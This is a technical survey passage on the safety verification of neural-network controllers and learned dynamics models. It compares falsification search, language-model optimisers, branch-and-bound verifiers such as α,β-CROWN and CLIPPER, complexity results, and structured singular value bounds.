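Turning simulations into a worst-case bound requires a grid over $\mathcal{Z}$ and a limit on how much $v$ can change between grid points. In the running example, a grid with ten values on each of the 15 axes requires $10^{15}$ runs. The bound must still allow for $v$ changing by about 0.19 between those grid points, so it would be 0.20 when the true value is 0.0123. A grid fine enough to prove the 13 safe steps would require about $10^{29}$ runs, whereas interval arithmetic proves them safe with 13 multiplications and 13 additions.

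### Searching a learned model of the real system

Engineers call this kind of search falsification when they apply it to a complete system and its requirements. Each experiment on a real machine or a detailed simulator can take a lot of time or resources, so several tools learn a faster, less resource-intensive model of the system, search that model, and test the result on the original system.

Kötz and colleagues start with one experiment under a random input. They train a small neural network to predict the rate of change of the state, then use symbolic regression to replace the network with a short formula. Using this formula, an optimal control solver looks for the input that violates the requirement most strongly. They then apply that input to the original system. If the system still satisfies the requirement, they add the new trajectory to the training data and repeat, up to ten times.

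In the test system, a neural network controller holds a magnet above a coil. The first requirement is that whenever the magnet leaves a tolerance band around its target position, it returns within two seconds and stays there for one second. The second has the same form with a wider band. The third specifies the magnet's position during the first three seconds. The solver violated the first two requirements by changing the target so often that the magnet never had time to settle.

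Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser on the same requirements. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of experiments per successful run. FReaK, the strongest established tool, also learns a model of the system, but its model is linear in transformed coordinates.

| Requirement | Optimal control, at most 10 experiments | Language model, at most 100 | FReaK | Uniform random inputs |
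|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling, narrow band | 10 of 10, 3.0 | 1 of 10, 97 | 10 of 10, 2.0 | 10 of 10, 38.6 |
| Settling, wider band | 10 of 10, 2.4 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 30.9 | 0 of 10 |
| First three seconds | 6 of 10, 4.8 | 10 of 10, 1.0 | 10 of 10, 192.3 | 0 of 10 |

The figure of 4.8 is too favorable because it leaves out the four failed runs. If an engineer restarted after each failure, the expected total would be about 11 experiments, still far below 192. The methods also use different descriptions of the input signals, so the comparison is approximate.

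#### Violations that exist only in the model

A violation found in the learned model is spurious if it does not occur in the real system. Search makes spurious violations more likely because it selects trajectories on which the model's errors overstate the violation. Suppose a thousand candidate trajectories all have a true violation of −0.1, where negative values are safe, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest error is typically about 0.16, so the search finds a violation of about 0.06 although every candidate is safe.

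The optimiser can also exploit errors in the numerical method. Kötz and colleagues fixed the solver's time steps because a solver that could vary them might make them so long that the integration error alone caused a violation of the requirement. In one of their successful runs, the solver predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the real system gave −2.01. The model's error of 0.12 did not affect the outcome, but an error of that size could have if the predicted value had been −0.1.

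*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) trains a network that maps the initial state, the input signal and the time directly to the state. It then applies attacks developed for image classifiers, such as projected gradient steps, and replays each result in the original simulator. If the result is spurious, it excludes that input and searches again. This removes only one point from a continuous region, so the next search may return an almost identical input. Retraining on the failed trajectory, as Kötz and colleagues do, corrects the model near that trajectory.

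Kundu and colleagues took between 0.1 and 4.3 hours to train the networks for each system. They offer a decision tree as a faster alternative. The tree predicts robustness from the inputs, and its branches define the input region where predicted robustness is lowest. The tool then runs random simulations inside that region and retrains the tree if it hasn't found enough violations.

Engineers can rarely replay a predicted crash on a real drone, but they can use a more accurate simulator or check how far the trajectory strays from the training data. They can also include the one-step error bound $\varepsilon$ in the search as an extra disturbance. A violation found this way may still be spurious, but it rules out any sound certificate based on the same parameter set and error bound. Engineers then need better data or a different controller.

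The opposite error is harder to notice. If the model is wrong in a region where the real system is unsafe, the model may contain no violation for a search to find.

### Language models as optimisers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the ten latest inputs with their robustness values. They also gave it the time and signal values that determined each robustness value. The model proposed one new input at a time. It matched or beat the best competing tool on 14 of 21 requirements from an annual competition for verification tools. For six of the requirements, its first input caused a violation in all ten runs.

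Signal names explain part of this result. When the prompt only numbered the inputs, the smaller GPT-5 nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to make the car exceed its speed limit, and it failed in one run of ten. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. Most of the search is unnecessary once it is clear that more throttle means more speed. Names would not help in this way with a learned model whose states have no physical meaning.

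Some first-attempt successes may be due to easy benchmarks. GPT-5 nano broke the magnet's three-second requirement on its first attempt in every run, even without names or the requirement in the prompt, so its success there cannot come from understanding the task. Kötz and colleagues observe that inputs that jump between their extreme values often break simple requirements immediately. The benchmarks are also public, and the model's training data may include them.

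The language model found no violations for four of the 21 requirements, including two on gear changes, which give flat robustness values. It was limited to 100 simulations, while the competing tools could use 1,500. For the car, it took 82 seconds on average to make each proposal, so the method saves time only when a simulation is slow. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest combining it with a numerical optimiser, which could refine the language model's first guesses.

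### Using certified bounds to narrow the search

A search can use certified bounds to skip parts of its search space. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) studies control programs with several branches. A program with four branches can follow about a million different branch sequences over ten steps, and an ordinary falsification tool would have to search each one.

RampoNN arranges the sequences in a tree and models the machine's dynamics with a neural network. For each partial sequence, it computes a certified range for the robustness of all possible continuations. If the entire range is positive, every continuation is safe and RampoNN drops that part of the tree. If the entire range is negative, every continuation is unsafe. If the range spans zero, RampoNN examines the next branches, and it passes any full sequence that remains undecided to a conventional falsification tool.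 This reduced the time to find violations by up to 98.27%.

The pruning works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues use networks with polynomial activation functions, whose ranges they can bound more closely than those of ReLU networks. For their largest polynomial network modelling an engine, the certified set had about 20 times the volume of the set found by sampling. The paper's text gives the increase as 19%, but the volumes in its table give 1,901%. A ReLU network of the same shape gave a set about 18,700 times too large. With ReLU networks, almost every sequence remained undecided.

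In a case study on the engine, RampoNN found a violation in the first version of the controller after 40 seconds. A repaired version removed that violation but introduced another, which took 64 seconds to find. For the third version, RampoNN ran for 17 minutes and found none. The certified ranges had ruled out violations in most sequences, provided the assumed limit on the network's model error is correct. For the few sequences that remained undecided, the result depends on the search having found no violation. Proving them safe would require splitting them further.

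## Exact verification by branch and bound, and its cost

A linear relaxation can be too loose to prove that a safe system is safe, and a search that finds no violation proves nothing. Branch and bound uses both, and splits the problem into smaller parts wherever neither gives an answer. It keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only the whole set $\mathcal{Z}$ of initial states, parameters and disturbances, and repeats four steps:

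1. Take a region from the list and compute a certified bound on the violation there.
2. If the bound is zero or negative, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, search the region for a violation, and stop if the search finds one.
4. If it finds none, split the region in two and add both parts to the list.

An empty list proves that the system is safe. If time runs out first, the largest bound over all the parts is still a certified bound on $V^*$, and usually tighter than the original. Splitting works because relaxations tighten as regions shrink, and the relaxation of a ReLU unit becomes exact once its input range lies on one side of zero.

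### An example with two regions

Suppose the next state of a model depends only on a disturbance $w$ between −1 and 1,

$$x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w - 0.5),$$

and must not exceed 0.6. As $w$ increases, $x_1$ stays at 0 until $w = 0$, climbs to 0.5 at $w = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $w = 1$. The worst-case violation is therefore −0.1, and the system is safe.

To bound $x_1$ from above, CROWN replaces the first unit with its upper line, $(w+1)/2$, and the second with a lower line, $\alpha(w - 0.5)$:

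$$x_1 \le 0.5 + \alpha + (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,w.$$

The best slope, $\alpha = 0.25$, gives $x_1 \le 0.75$ and an upper bound of +0.15 on the violation. Because this bound is positive, the relaxation cannot prove safety over the whole range. A search finds no violation value above −0.1, so it does not produce a counterexample either, and the region remains undecided.

Branch and bound now splits the interval at $w = 0$. In the left half both units are off, so $x_1 = 0$ and the violation is −0.6. In the right half the first unit is always on, and the bound becomes $\alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)w$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ this equals 0.5 everywhere, so the violation is at most −0.1. Both halves are safe, which completes the proof. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0, the right half would have needed another split at $w = 0.5$.

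Splitting can also help the search. If the limit were 0.4, the system would be unsafe, but gradient ascent from $w = -0.5$ would never move because the slope there is zero. The bound would rule out the left half, and a new search in the right half would climb towards the peak at 0.5.

### The α,β-CROWN procedure

The verifier α,β-CROWN starts with the steps that need the least computation. As Li and colleagues describe, it first runs projected gradient search from a large batch of starting points. If that finds no violation, it computes one bound over the whole region. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the region and runs a new search in each part. It returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit.

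The choice of which input to split has a large effect on the running time. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. A better rule halves the range of the input with the largest $|a_i|(u_i - \ell_i)$, where $a_i$ is the input's coefficient in the linear bound that CROWN has just computed and $u_i - \ell_i$ is the width of its range. For the earlier two-input network, the lower bound was $-1.75x_1 - 0.875x_2 - 35.875$ and both ranges had width 4. The product is 7 for $x_1$ and 3.5 for $x_2$, so the verifier splits $x_1$.

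The verifier can split on a ReLU unit instead of an input, treating the cases "on" and "off" separately. This suits networks with many inputs, where halving one input's range changes little. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the default rule in α,β-CROWN estimates the benefit of splitting each unit, then computes actual bounds for the few most promising ones.

A split on a unit adds a constraint that ordinary CROWN cannot use. Suppose a branch fixes a unit with input $w$ to off, so that $w \le 0$, and the upper bound on the violation there is $w - 0.2$. Over the original range from −1 to 1 this reaches 0.8, but only at $w = 1$, which the branch excludes. For any $\beta \ge 0$ the term $-\beta w$ cannot be negative when $w \le 0$, so

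$$(1 - \beta)\,w - 0.2$$

is also a valid upper bound. With $\beta = 1$ it equals −0.2, which proves the branch safe. With a single input, the verifier could simply shorten the range. The input of a hidden unit usually depends on many quantities at once, however, and then no smaller box expresses the constraint exactly. The verifier adjusts the multipliers $\beta$ by gradient steps together with the slopes $\alpha$.

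Bounding one region takes about as much computation as one backward gradient pass. Since every region requires the same operations on different numbers, a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of regions at once. Li and colleagues cite limited use of this hardware as a main reason older exact methods scale poorly.

Splitting on units makes the method complete for ReLU networks. With $n$ units there are at most $2^n$ on/off combinations, and the network is linear within each one, so a linear program finds the exact maximum for that combination. Splitting only on inputs also settles every instance, except possibly those where $V^*$ is exactly zero, because the bounds can then approach zero from above without reaching it.

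### What the complexity results cover

The number of combinations grows exponentially, and probably no algorithm can avoid this in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. If the output constraints describe a forbidden state, such an input is a violation. Checking a proposed violation only requires running the network. But an algorithm that could decide in polynomial time whether a violation exists, for every instance, would make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time too, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

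The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements $q_1, q_2, q_3$ to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Adding up $y$ over all clauses gives the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula holds, so finding an input with that output solves the formula. Additional units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

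A one-step learned model can be any ReLU network, so verifying learned models is at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that a particular trained model is hard to verify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving safety is still hard in the worst case for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

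A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and up to $n$ units in each hidden layer has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces, and a verifier can examine them one by one. With one hidden layer of 100 units, this bound is about 10,000 pieces for two inputs and $10^{12}$ for six. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach is essentially the best possible under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case.

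A longer horizon increases both numbers in the exponent, because each simulated step adds layers and each new disturbance adds an input. Depth alone makes the problem hard. Froese and colleagues show that when the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even with a single input. They also prove that approximating the largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, so accepting a slightly loose bound does not avoid the hardness.

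The number of boxes grows in the same way when ranges are split. With 300 disturbances, as in the earlier six-state example, halving every range once would produce about $2 \times 10^{90}$ boxes. Branch and bound is practical only when most of these splits are unnecessary.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard after small random changes to the weights. This matters for learned models because their weights come from noisy data, so they might be expected to avoid hard instances that depend on exact weight values. The analysis adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. With this noise, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

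The argument again encodes a formula, this time with $m$ clauses. The network's largest output is $m/3$ if all clauses can be satisfied at once, and at most $0.3m$ if every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The gap between these cases and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to $m$, but noise this small almost never closes the gap. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

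In practice, the running time depends heavily on the size of the region. Katz and colleagues tested networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype collision avoidance system for drones. For one input, they proved that changing each entry by up to $\delta$ could not change the network's advice. The proof took 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$, 22 minutes for $\delta = 0.05$ and 4 hours for $\delta = 0.1$. On the safety properties they tested, the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300.

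### Integer programs, satisfiability solvers and grids

Other exact or nearly exact methods differ mainly in the systems they can represent:

| Method | Controllers and learned models | Equations of motion | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU and other piecewise-linear units | Linear, or enclosed between piecewise-linear functions | On/off choices |
| Reluplex | ReLU units | Linear | Case splits |
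| dReal | Smooth and piecewise functions | Nonlinear | Variables and network size |
| Branch and bound with CROWN | Any unit with a linear relaxation | Any function with a linear relaxation | Regions |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | Any controller whose output can be bounded at each state | Nonlinear | State dimensions |

Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU unit with a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input $x$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, then $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ holds exactly when some such $z$ satisfies

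$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le uz, \qquad y \le x - \ell(1 - z).$$

Setting $z = 1$ forces $y = x$, and $z = 0$ forces $y = 0$. A sigmoid or tanh unit has no exact description of this kind.

Satisfiability solvers look for values that satisfy a logical formula, or prove that there are none. Reluplex handles ReLU units by extending the simplex method for linear constraints. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs one violation at a time, splitting into cases only when repairs are not enough. The solver dReal accepts a wider range of functions, but it timed out on most of the larger networks in the comparison by Mathiesen and colleagues.

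Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards in time and stores, for every state on a grid, the worst violation that can still follow. In discrete time, the calculation starts from $J_N(x) = g(x)$ and continues with

$$J_k(x) = \max\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{w \in \mathbb{W}} J_{k+1}\big(f(x, w)\big) \Big\}.$$

The largest $J_0(x)$ over the initial states is $V^*$. The continuous-time version is a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. The method can represent reachable sets of any shape, so it avoids the wrapping effect. However, the grid solution is approximate, and a strict proof has to allow for that error.

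*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that act on inaccurate estimates of the state. For a rover steered by a neural network, α,β-CROWN bounded the steering command at each grid point, and the solver assumed the worst command within those bounds. NNV, a tool that propagates sets and encloses them in new boxes at every step, produced a set of potentially unsafe starting states 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on one graphics processor. In another test, 10,000 random simulations from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the grid method found.

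All these systems had three states. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million entries for three states, $10^{12}$ for six and $10^{24}$ for twelve.

### Fixed parameters in dynamic programming

The backward calculation, a form of dynamic programming, cannot hold an unknown parameter $\theta$ constant if its table covers only the state. For each table entry, the inner maximum is taken over both $\theta$ and $w$, so the worst $\theta$ can differ from one entry to another.

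In the earlier example $x_{k+1} = \theta - x_k$, with $\theta$ in $[0, 1]$ and $x_0 = 0$, the constraint $x \ge -0.5$ holds for every fixed $\theta$. The table's entry for $x = 1$ is based on $\theta = 0$, which takes the state to −1. But the system can reach 1 only if $\theta = 1$, and it then returns to 0. Because the entry depends only on $x$, it doesn't account for which $\theta$ led there, so the table shows a violation of 0.5 that no fixed $\theta$ can produce.

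Adding $\theta$ to the state works here as it does for set propagation, but it adds one grid dimension per parameter. One can also compute a separate table for each value of $\theta$ and take the largest result. Lin and colleagues do this for controller settings when they compare pairs of gains for an aircraft that has to stay on a runway. For a continuous range of $\theta$, this method also needs a bound on how much the result can change between the chosen values.

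Branch and bound on the unrolled model needs neither remedy, because the verifier can split the range of $\theta$ as it would for any other input, and $\theta$ still stays constant throughout each run.

### CLIPPER on twelve benchmark problems

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reported results for CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool from their *Closing the Loop* paper. CLIPPER bounds the nonlinear equations of motion above and below by linear functions with adjustable slopes, and combines these bounds with the relaxed controller in one graph covering all time steps. It can split the set of possible states at any step, including the first. For example, it can divide the possible states at step 15 into two boxes and bound the rest of the run separately for each. On two problems, this reduced the volume of the final enclosures by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with splitting only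 the initial set into the same number of parts, but took 15% to 25% longer.

CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify dynamical systems. Each problem has a neural network controller and requires the system to reach a goal, avoid unsafe states or both. CLIPPER produced results for 10 of the 12. The study counts eight of the specifications as true and four as false. CLIPPER certified six of the true ones and computed enclosures for all four false ones. CORA produced results for eight problems, and the other four tools for four to seven each. None of them solved a problem that CLIPPER could not.

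The table gives selected running times in seconds. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify use mixed-integer programming.

| Problem | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12 | 111 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
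| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No result | No result | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No result | No result | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The mixed-integer tools could not handle eight of the problems, seven of them because the controller has sigmoid or tanh units. On the problems they supported, CLIPPER was 3.5 to more than 1,000 times faster.

No tool in the comparison proved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking specification, although the study counts both among the eight true ones. The docking system has only four states and linear equations of motion, so the number of states does not explain that result. However, its starting region is large, with each position coordinate anywhere from 70 to 106, and its controller has two layers of 256 tanh units.

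Akinwande and colleagues also tested whether tighter relaxations are worth the extra time by bounding the unicycle's state at step 15 without splitting. Relaxing each elementary operation in a formula separately gave an enclosure with 3.3 times less volume than CLIPPER's relaxation, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Because the state has four dimensions, the enclosure's sides were about a quarter shorter on average. A verifier could use the extra time for splitting instead, but the test does not show which would give the tighter result.

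#### Specifications that do not hold

Simulations from random initial states indicated that four of the benchmark's specifications are false, at least for the discrete-time versions of these systems. Enclosures could not have shown this, and CLIPPER computed them for all four problems without determining whether the specifications hold. A simulated run that enters an unsafe state proves that the specification is false. Akinwande and colleagues say only that runs that never reach their goal suggest a failure.

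#### From known equations to learned dynamics

The study converts the benchmark's known equations of motion to discrete time by assuming the rate of change stays constant during each step, so its certificates do not cover the motion between steps or the approximation error. A learned model that directly predicts the next state needs no such conversion, but its certificate also omits the motion between steps and requires a bound on the model's error.

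CLIPPER's graph and its splitting of intermediate states should carry over directly to learned dynamics, since CROWN can relax a dynamics network in the same way as a controller network, but the running times probably will not. On all the benchmark problems, CLIPPER split only states, not controller units, because most of the relaxation error came from the equations of motion. In the first pass, only seven of the 500 ReLU units in the unicycle's controller had input bounds that included both signs. With a learned model in the loop, splitting on units could become necessary.

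Another experiment included a learned component besides the controller. In an emergency braking system, one network generates the camera image for a given distance to an obstacle, and a second chooses the braking force from that image. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with a simple stopping-distance argument that requires no network analysis, and left 2,752 open. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the rest will require splitting on the controller's units. The system has only two state variables and linear equations of motion, yet the experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

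### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Even a complete verifier usually analyzes a slightly different network from the deployed one. The proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer running it rounds after every operation. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$. A network that computes $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ therefore returns 0, although the exact answer is 1. If the output must be at least 0.5, a proof in exact arithmetic is correct, but the deployed network still violates the requirement. The order of additions also matters, since $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ returns 1, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

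The verifier also rounds, which is why LeCates and Wu attach a caveat to their guarantees. A reported upper bound may lie slightly below the true one. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down would fix this but slow the calculation. Katz and colleagues left the problem to future work, and suggested repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic or producing proofs that a separate program can check.

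For most trained networks, rounding errors are small compared with the safety margin, but they can grow over a long run like any other model error. If rounding changes the state by $10^{-7}$ per step and the Lipschitz constant is 1.1, the formula for accumulated error gives about 0.014 after 100 steps, slightly more than the margin of 0.0133 in the 13-step running example. An engineer can account for rounding by bounding the error it adds in one step and adding that bound to $\varepsilon$. Violations need no such allowance, because the engineer can check them by running the deployed network on the input that the search found.

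## Measured gaps between analytic bounds and adversarial search

Branch and bound closes the gap between a certified bound and the largest violation found, but only if it finishes. On larger problems, a gap often remains, and an engineer must work out how serious it is and whether to tighten the bound or search for a larger violation.

### Measuring a gap and finding its cause

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference $\bar V - v_{\text{found}}$. In the running example, the error-growth bound with a constant error limit shows that the violation over 10 steps is at most −0.0115. Gradient ascent finds the true worst case of −0.0987, so the difference is 0.087. This difference has the units of the constraint, so a gap in metres cannot be compared with a gap in degrees.

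A ratio has no units, but it works only for quantities that stay well above zero. Violations can be negative or close to zero, so the ratio of the largest state sizes is more useful. Here it is 1.488/1.401, so the bound is 6% too wide.

Researchers often report the volumes of reachable sets, which depend heavily on the number of state variables. A set that is 10% too wide in every direction has 1.46 times the true volume with four state variables and 3.1 times with twelve. Volume also ignores direction. An enclosure could be ten times too wide parallel to a wall but exact towards it, and the excess would increase the volume without affecting the safety proof.

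The number of certified steps relates most directly to safety, but it depends on the constraint. With the constraint $|x| \le 1.5$, the constant error limit proves safety for 10 steps and the exact calculation for 13. If the constraint were $|x| \le 2$, both would prove safety for any number of steps, although their bounds on the state would still differ.

To find the cause of a gap, an engineer can improve one bound while leaving the other alone. If a tighter method lowers $\bar V$ by 0.05, at least 0.05 of the gap was conservatism. Likewise, if a stronger search raises $v_{\text{found}}$, at least that much of the gap was a shortfall of the earlier search. In the 10-step example, making the error limit proportional to the state lowers the bound to −0.0987 and closes the gap, so all of it was conservatism. At step 14, interval arithmetic gives 0.0123, while a million random samples reach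 only about −0.4. Gradient ascent then finds 0.0123, so that gap came entirely from the random search.

### The structured singular value

Control engineers have compared upper and lower bounds in this way since the 1980s, using the structured singular value, written $\mu$. It measures how much uncertainty a linear feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The matrix $M$ describes how the known part of the loop responds to a signal at one frequency. A second matrix, $\Delta$, contains the uncertain parts in blocks along its diagonal. A block may be a real parameter, such as a mass, or a matrix of complex numbers that represents neglected dynamics. Guglielmi, Rehman and Kressner (2016), in *A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values*, give the standard definition:

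$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\| : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}}.$$

The determinant is zero when a signal can travel around the loop and return unchanged, which puts the loop on the edge of instability. The norm $\|\Delta\|$ is the size of the largest block. A large $\mu$ therefore means a small uncertainty can destabilise the loop. If no allowed $\Delta$ can destabilise it, $\mu$ is zero. The stability margin is the inverse of the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies.

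In the running example, $a = 0.9 + 0.05\delta$ with $|\delta| \le 1$. The loop reaches the edge of instability at $a = 1$, where $\delta = 2$, so the largest $\mu$ is 0.5 and the margin is 2. The range of $a$ could double before the loop became unstable. However, disturbances, which this calculation omits, can push the state past the limit of 1.5 at step 14.

#### An upper bound from scaling matrices

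The ordinary norm $\|M\|$ is an upper bound on $\mu$, but it ignores the block structure. Suppose

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $1 - \delta_1\delta_2$. It vanishes only if at least one parameter has size 1 or more, so $\mu = 1$, while $\|M\| = 10$. Changing the units of the two signals removes this gap. For any invertible matrix $D$ that satisfies $D\Delta = \Delta D$ for all allowed $\Delta$, replacing $M$ with $DMD^{-1}$ leaves $\mu$ unchanged. With $D = \operatorname{diag}(1, 10)$, both nonzero entries become 1 and the norm equals $\mu$.

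When a parameter is real, this bound can still be loose because it also allows complex values. Roos, Lesprier and Biannic (2015), in *Systems Modeling Analysis and Control (SMAC) Toolbox*, use a second matrix, $G$, to exploit the fact that the parameter is real. Let a star denote the conjugate transpose and $j$ the imaginary unit. If $D$ is positive definite and commutes with every $\Delta$, and $G = G^*$ satisfies $G\Delta = \Delta^*G$, then

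$$M^*DM + j(GM - M^*G) \preceq \beta^2 D$$

implies $\mu(M) \le \beta$. To see why, take any $\Delta$ that makes the determinant zero. There are then nonzero vectors with $w = \Delta v$ and $v = Mw$. Multiplying the inequality by $w^*$ on the left and $w$ on the right cancels the terms with $G$ and leaves $v^*Dv \le \beta^2 w^*Dw$. The right-hand side is at most $\beta^2\|\Delta\|^2\, v^*Dv$, so $\|\Delta\|$ must be at least $1/\beta$. A semidefinite program finds the $D$ and $G$ that give the smallest $\beta$.

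The bound must hold at every frequency, and checking only a grid of frequencies can miss the worst one. In the running example, which has a single real parameter, $\mu$ is zero at all but two frequencies. It is 0.5 for constant signals and 0.026 for signals that change sign at every step. A grid that omits the frequency of constant signals would give a margin of 38 instead of 2. Roos and colleagues avoid this by computing the frequency interval on which each bound remains valid, and continuing until the intervals cover the whole range.

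#### A lower bound from power iteration

The search uses a different formula for $\mu$. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory that develops the SMAC software, describes $\mu$ as the largest absolute value of any real eigenvalue of $QM$, over all allowed uncertainties $Q$ of size at most 1. Any such $Q$ therefore gives a lower bound on $\mu$, and the search looks for one that makes this bound as large as possible.

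*Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (2022) describes how power iteration does this. Each iteration multiplies a vector by $M$, adjusts the result to fit the block structure, multiplies by the conjugate transpose of $M$, and adjusts again. The two multiplications resemble the forward simulation and backward pass of gradient ascent. With one unrestricted block, the procedure reduces to the usual iteration for the largest singular value.

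If the iteration converges, it gives a local maximum and a specific $\Delta$ that destabilises the loop. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) also relies on every local maximum being a valid lower bound. ONERA reports that the iteration usually converges when some uncertainties are complex, but often cycles when all are real.

Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that deciding whether $\mu$ exceeds a given value is NP-hard if any of the uncertainties are real. They concluded that exact methods are probably futile except for small problems. As with ReLU networks, the result concerns the hardest instances, and the gaps on engineering problems are often much smaller than it might suggest.

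### Which bound caused the gaps in practice

Roos and colleagues compared upper and lower bounds on 36 problems, most of them models of physical systems such as aircraft, satellites and a hard disk drive. For the 29 problems with only real uncertainties, the upper bound exceeded the best lower bound by 12.71% on average. For the seven with complex or mixed uncertainties, the average gap was 0.39%.

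The average for real uncertainties is misleading, because the gap was practically zero on 19 of the 29 problems and a single launcher model accounts for more than half of the total. Roos and colleagues then applied branch and bound to the other ten, which lowered the upper bounds and left the lower bounds unchanged:

| Problem | Lower bound from search | Upper bound from scaling | Upper bound after branch and bound |
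|---|---|---|---|
| Academic example | 1.711 | 2.413 | 1.711 |
| Rigid aircraft | 0.184 | 0.228 | 0.184 |
| Fighter aircraft | 1.667 | 2.224 | 1.700 |
| Launcher | 0.862 | 2.724 | 0.948 |
| Biochemical network | 753 | 894 | 754 |

The average gap fell to 0.42%, so nearly all of the earlier gap had been conservatism. The 0.42% is the average of the individual gaps that Roos and colleagues list, although ONERA's web page gives 0.95% for the same comparison. If the launcher's uncertainties are scaled so that their allowed range has size 1, the improved upper bound of 0.948 proves stability over that range, which the earlier bound of 2.724 did not.

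Standard branch and bound took about ten hours to tighten the bounds to a gap below 10% for the biochemical network, and never reached that gap for the launcher. Splitting the parameters with the most influence on $\mu$, instead of those with the widest ranges, achieved it in 25 minutes for the network and 15 minutes for the launcher.

These results depend on a good search. On the 29 real problems, power iteration fell short of the best known lower bound by 44% on average. A method that gradually moves the system's eigenvalues towards instability fell short by 0.9% and took less time. An engineer who used only power iteration could have blamed the upper bound for a gap that came from the search.

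Even the better search sometimes failed. On the hard disk drive, it gave 0.988, while a combination of three search methods gave 1.214. With the same scaling as before, the better search would have missed the instability within the allowed range.

In a small example from Guglielmi and colleagues, the search causes almost the entire gap between the bounds. For a 3 × 3 matrix with one real and one complex uncertainty, a standard Matlab function gave a lower bound of 0.981 and an upper bound of 2.248. Their gradient method raised the lower bound to 2.246. The function's answer was not a local optimum, because its real uncertainty was only 37% as large as the complex one, and both must have the same size at a local optimum of this problem. Checking such a condition takes far less work than running another search.

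These percentages do not carry over directly to learned dynamical models. They come from linear systems whose parameters stay fixed, and they concern stability rather than a limit on the state over a given number of steps.

### Sampling and ellipsoids on a learned double integrator

An early comparison on a learned model is the 2020 experiment of Lew and Pavone. They chose a system simple enough to have a known answer, a double integrator in two dimensions:

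$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k.$$

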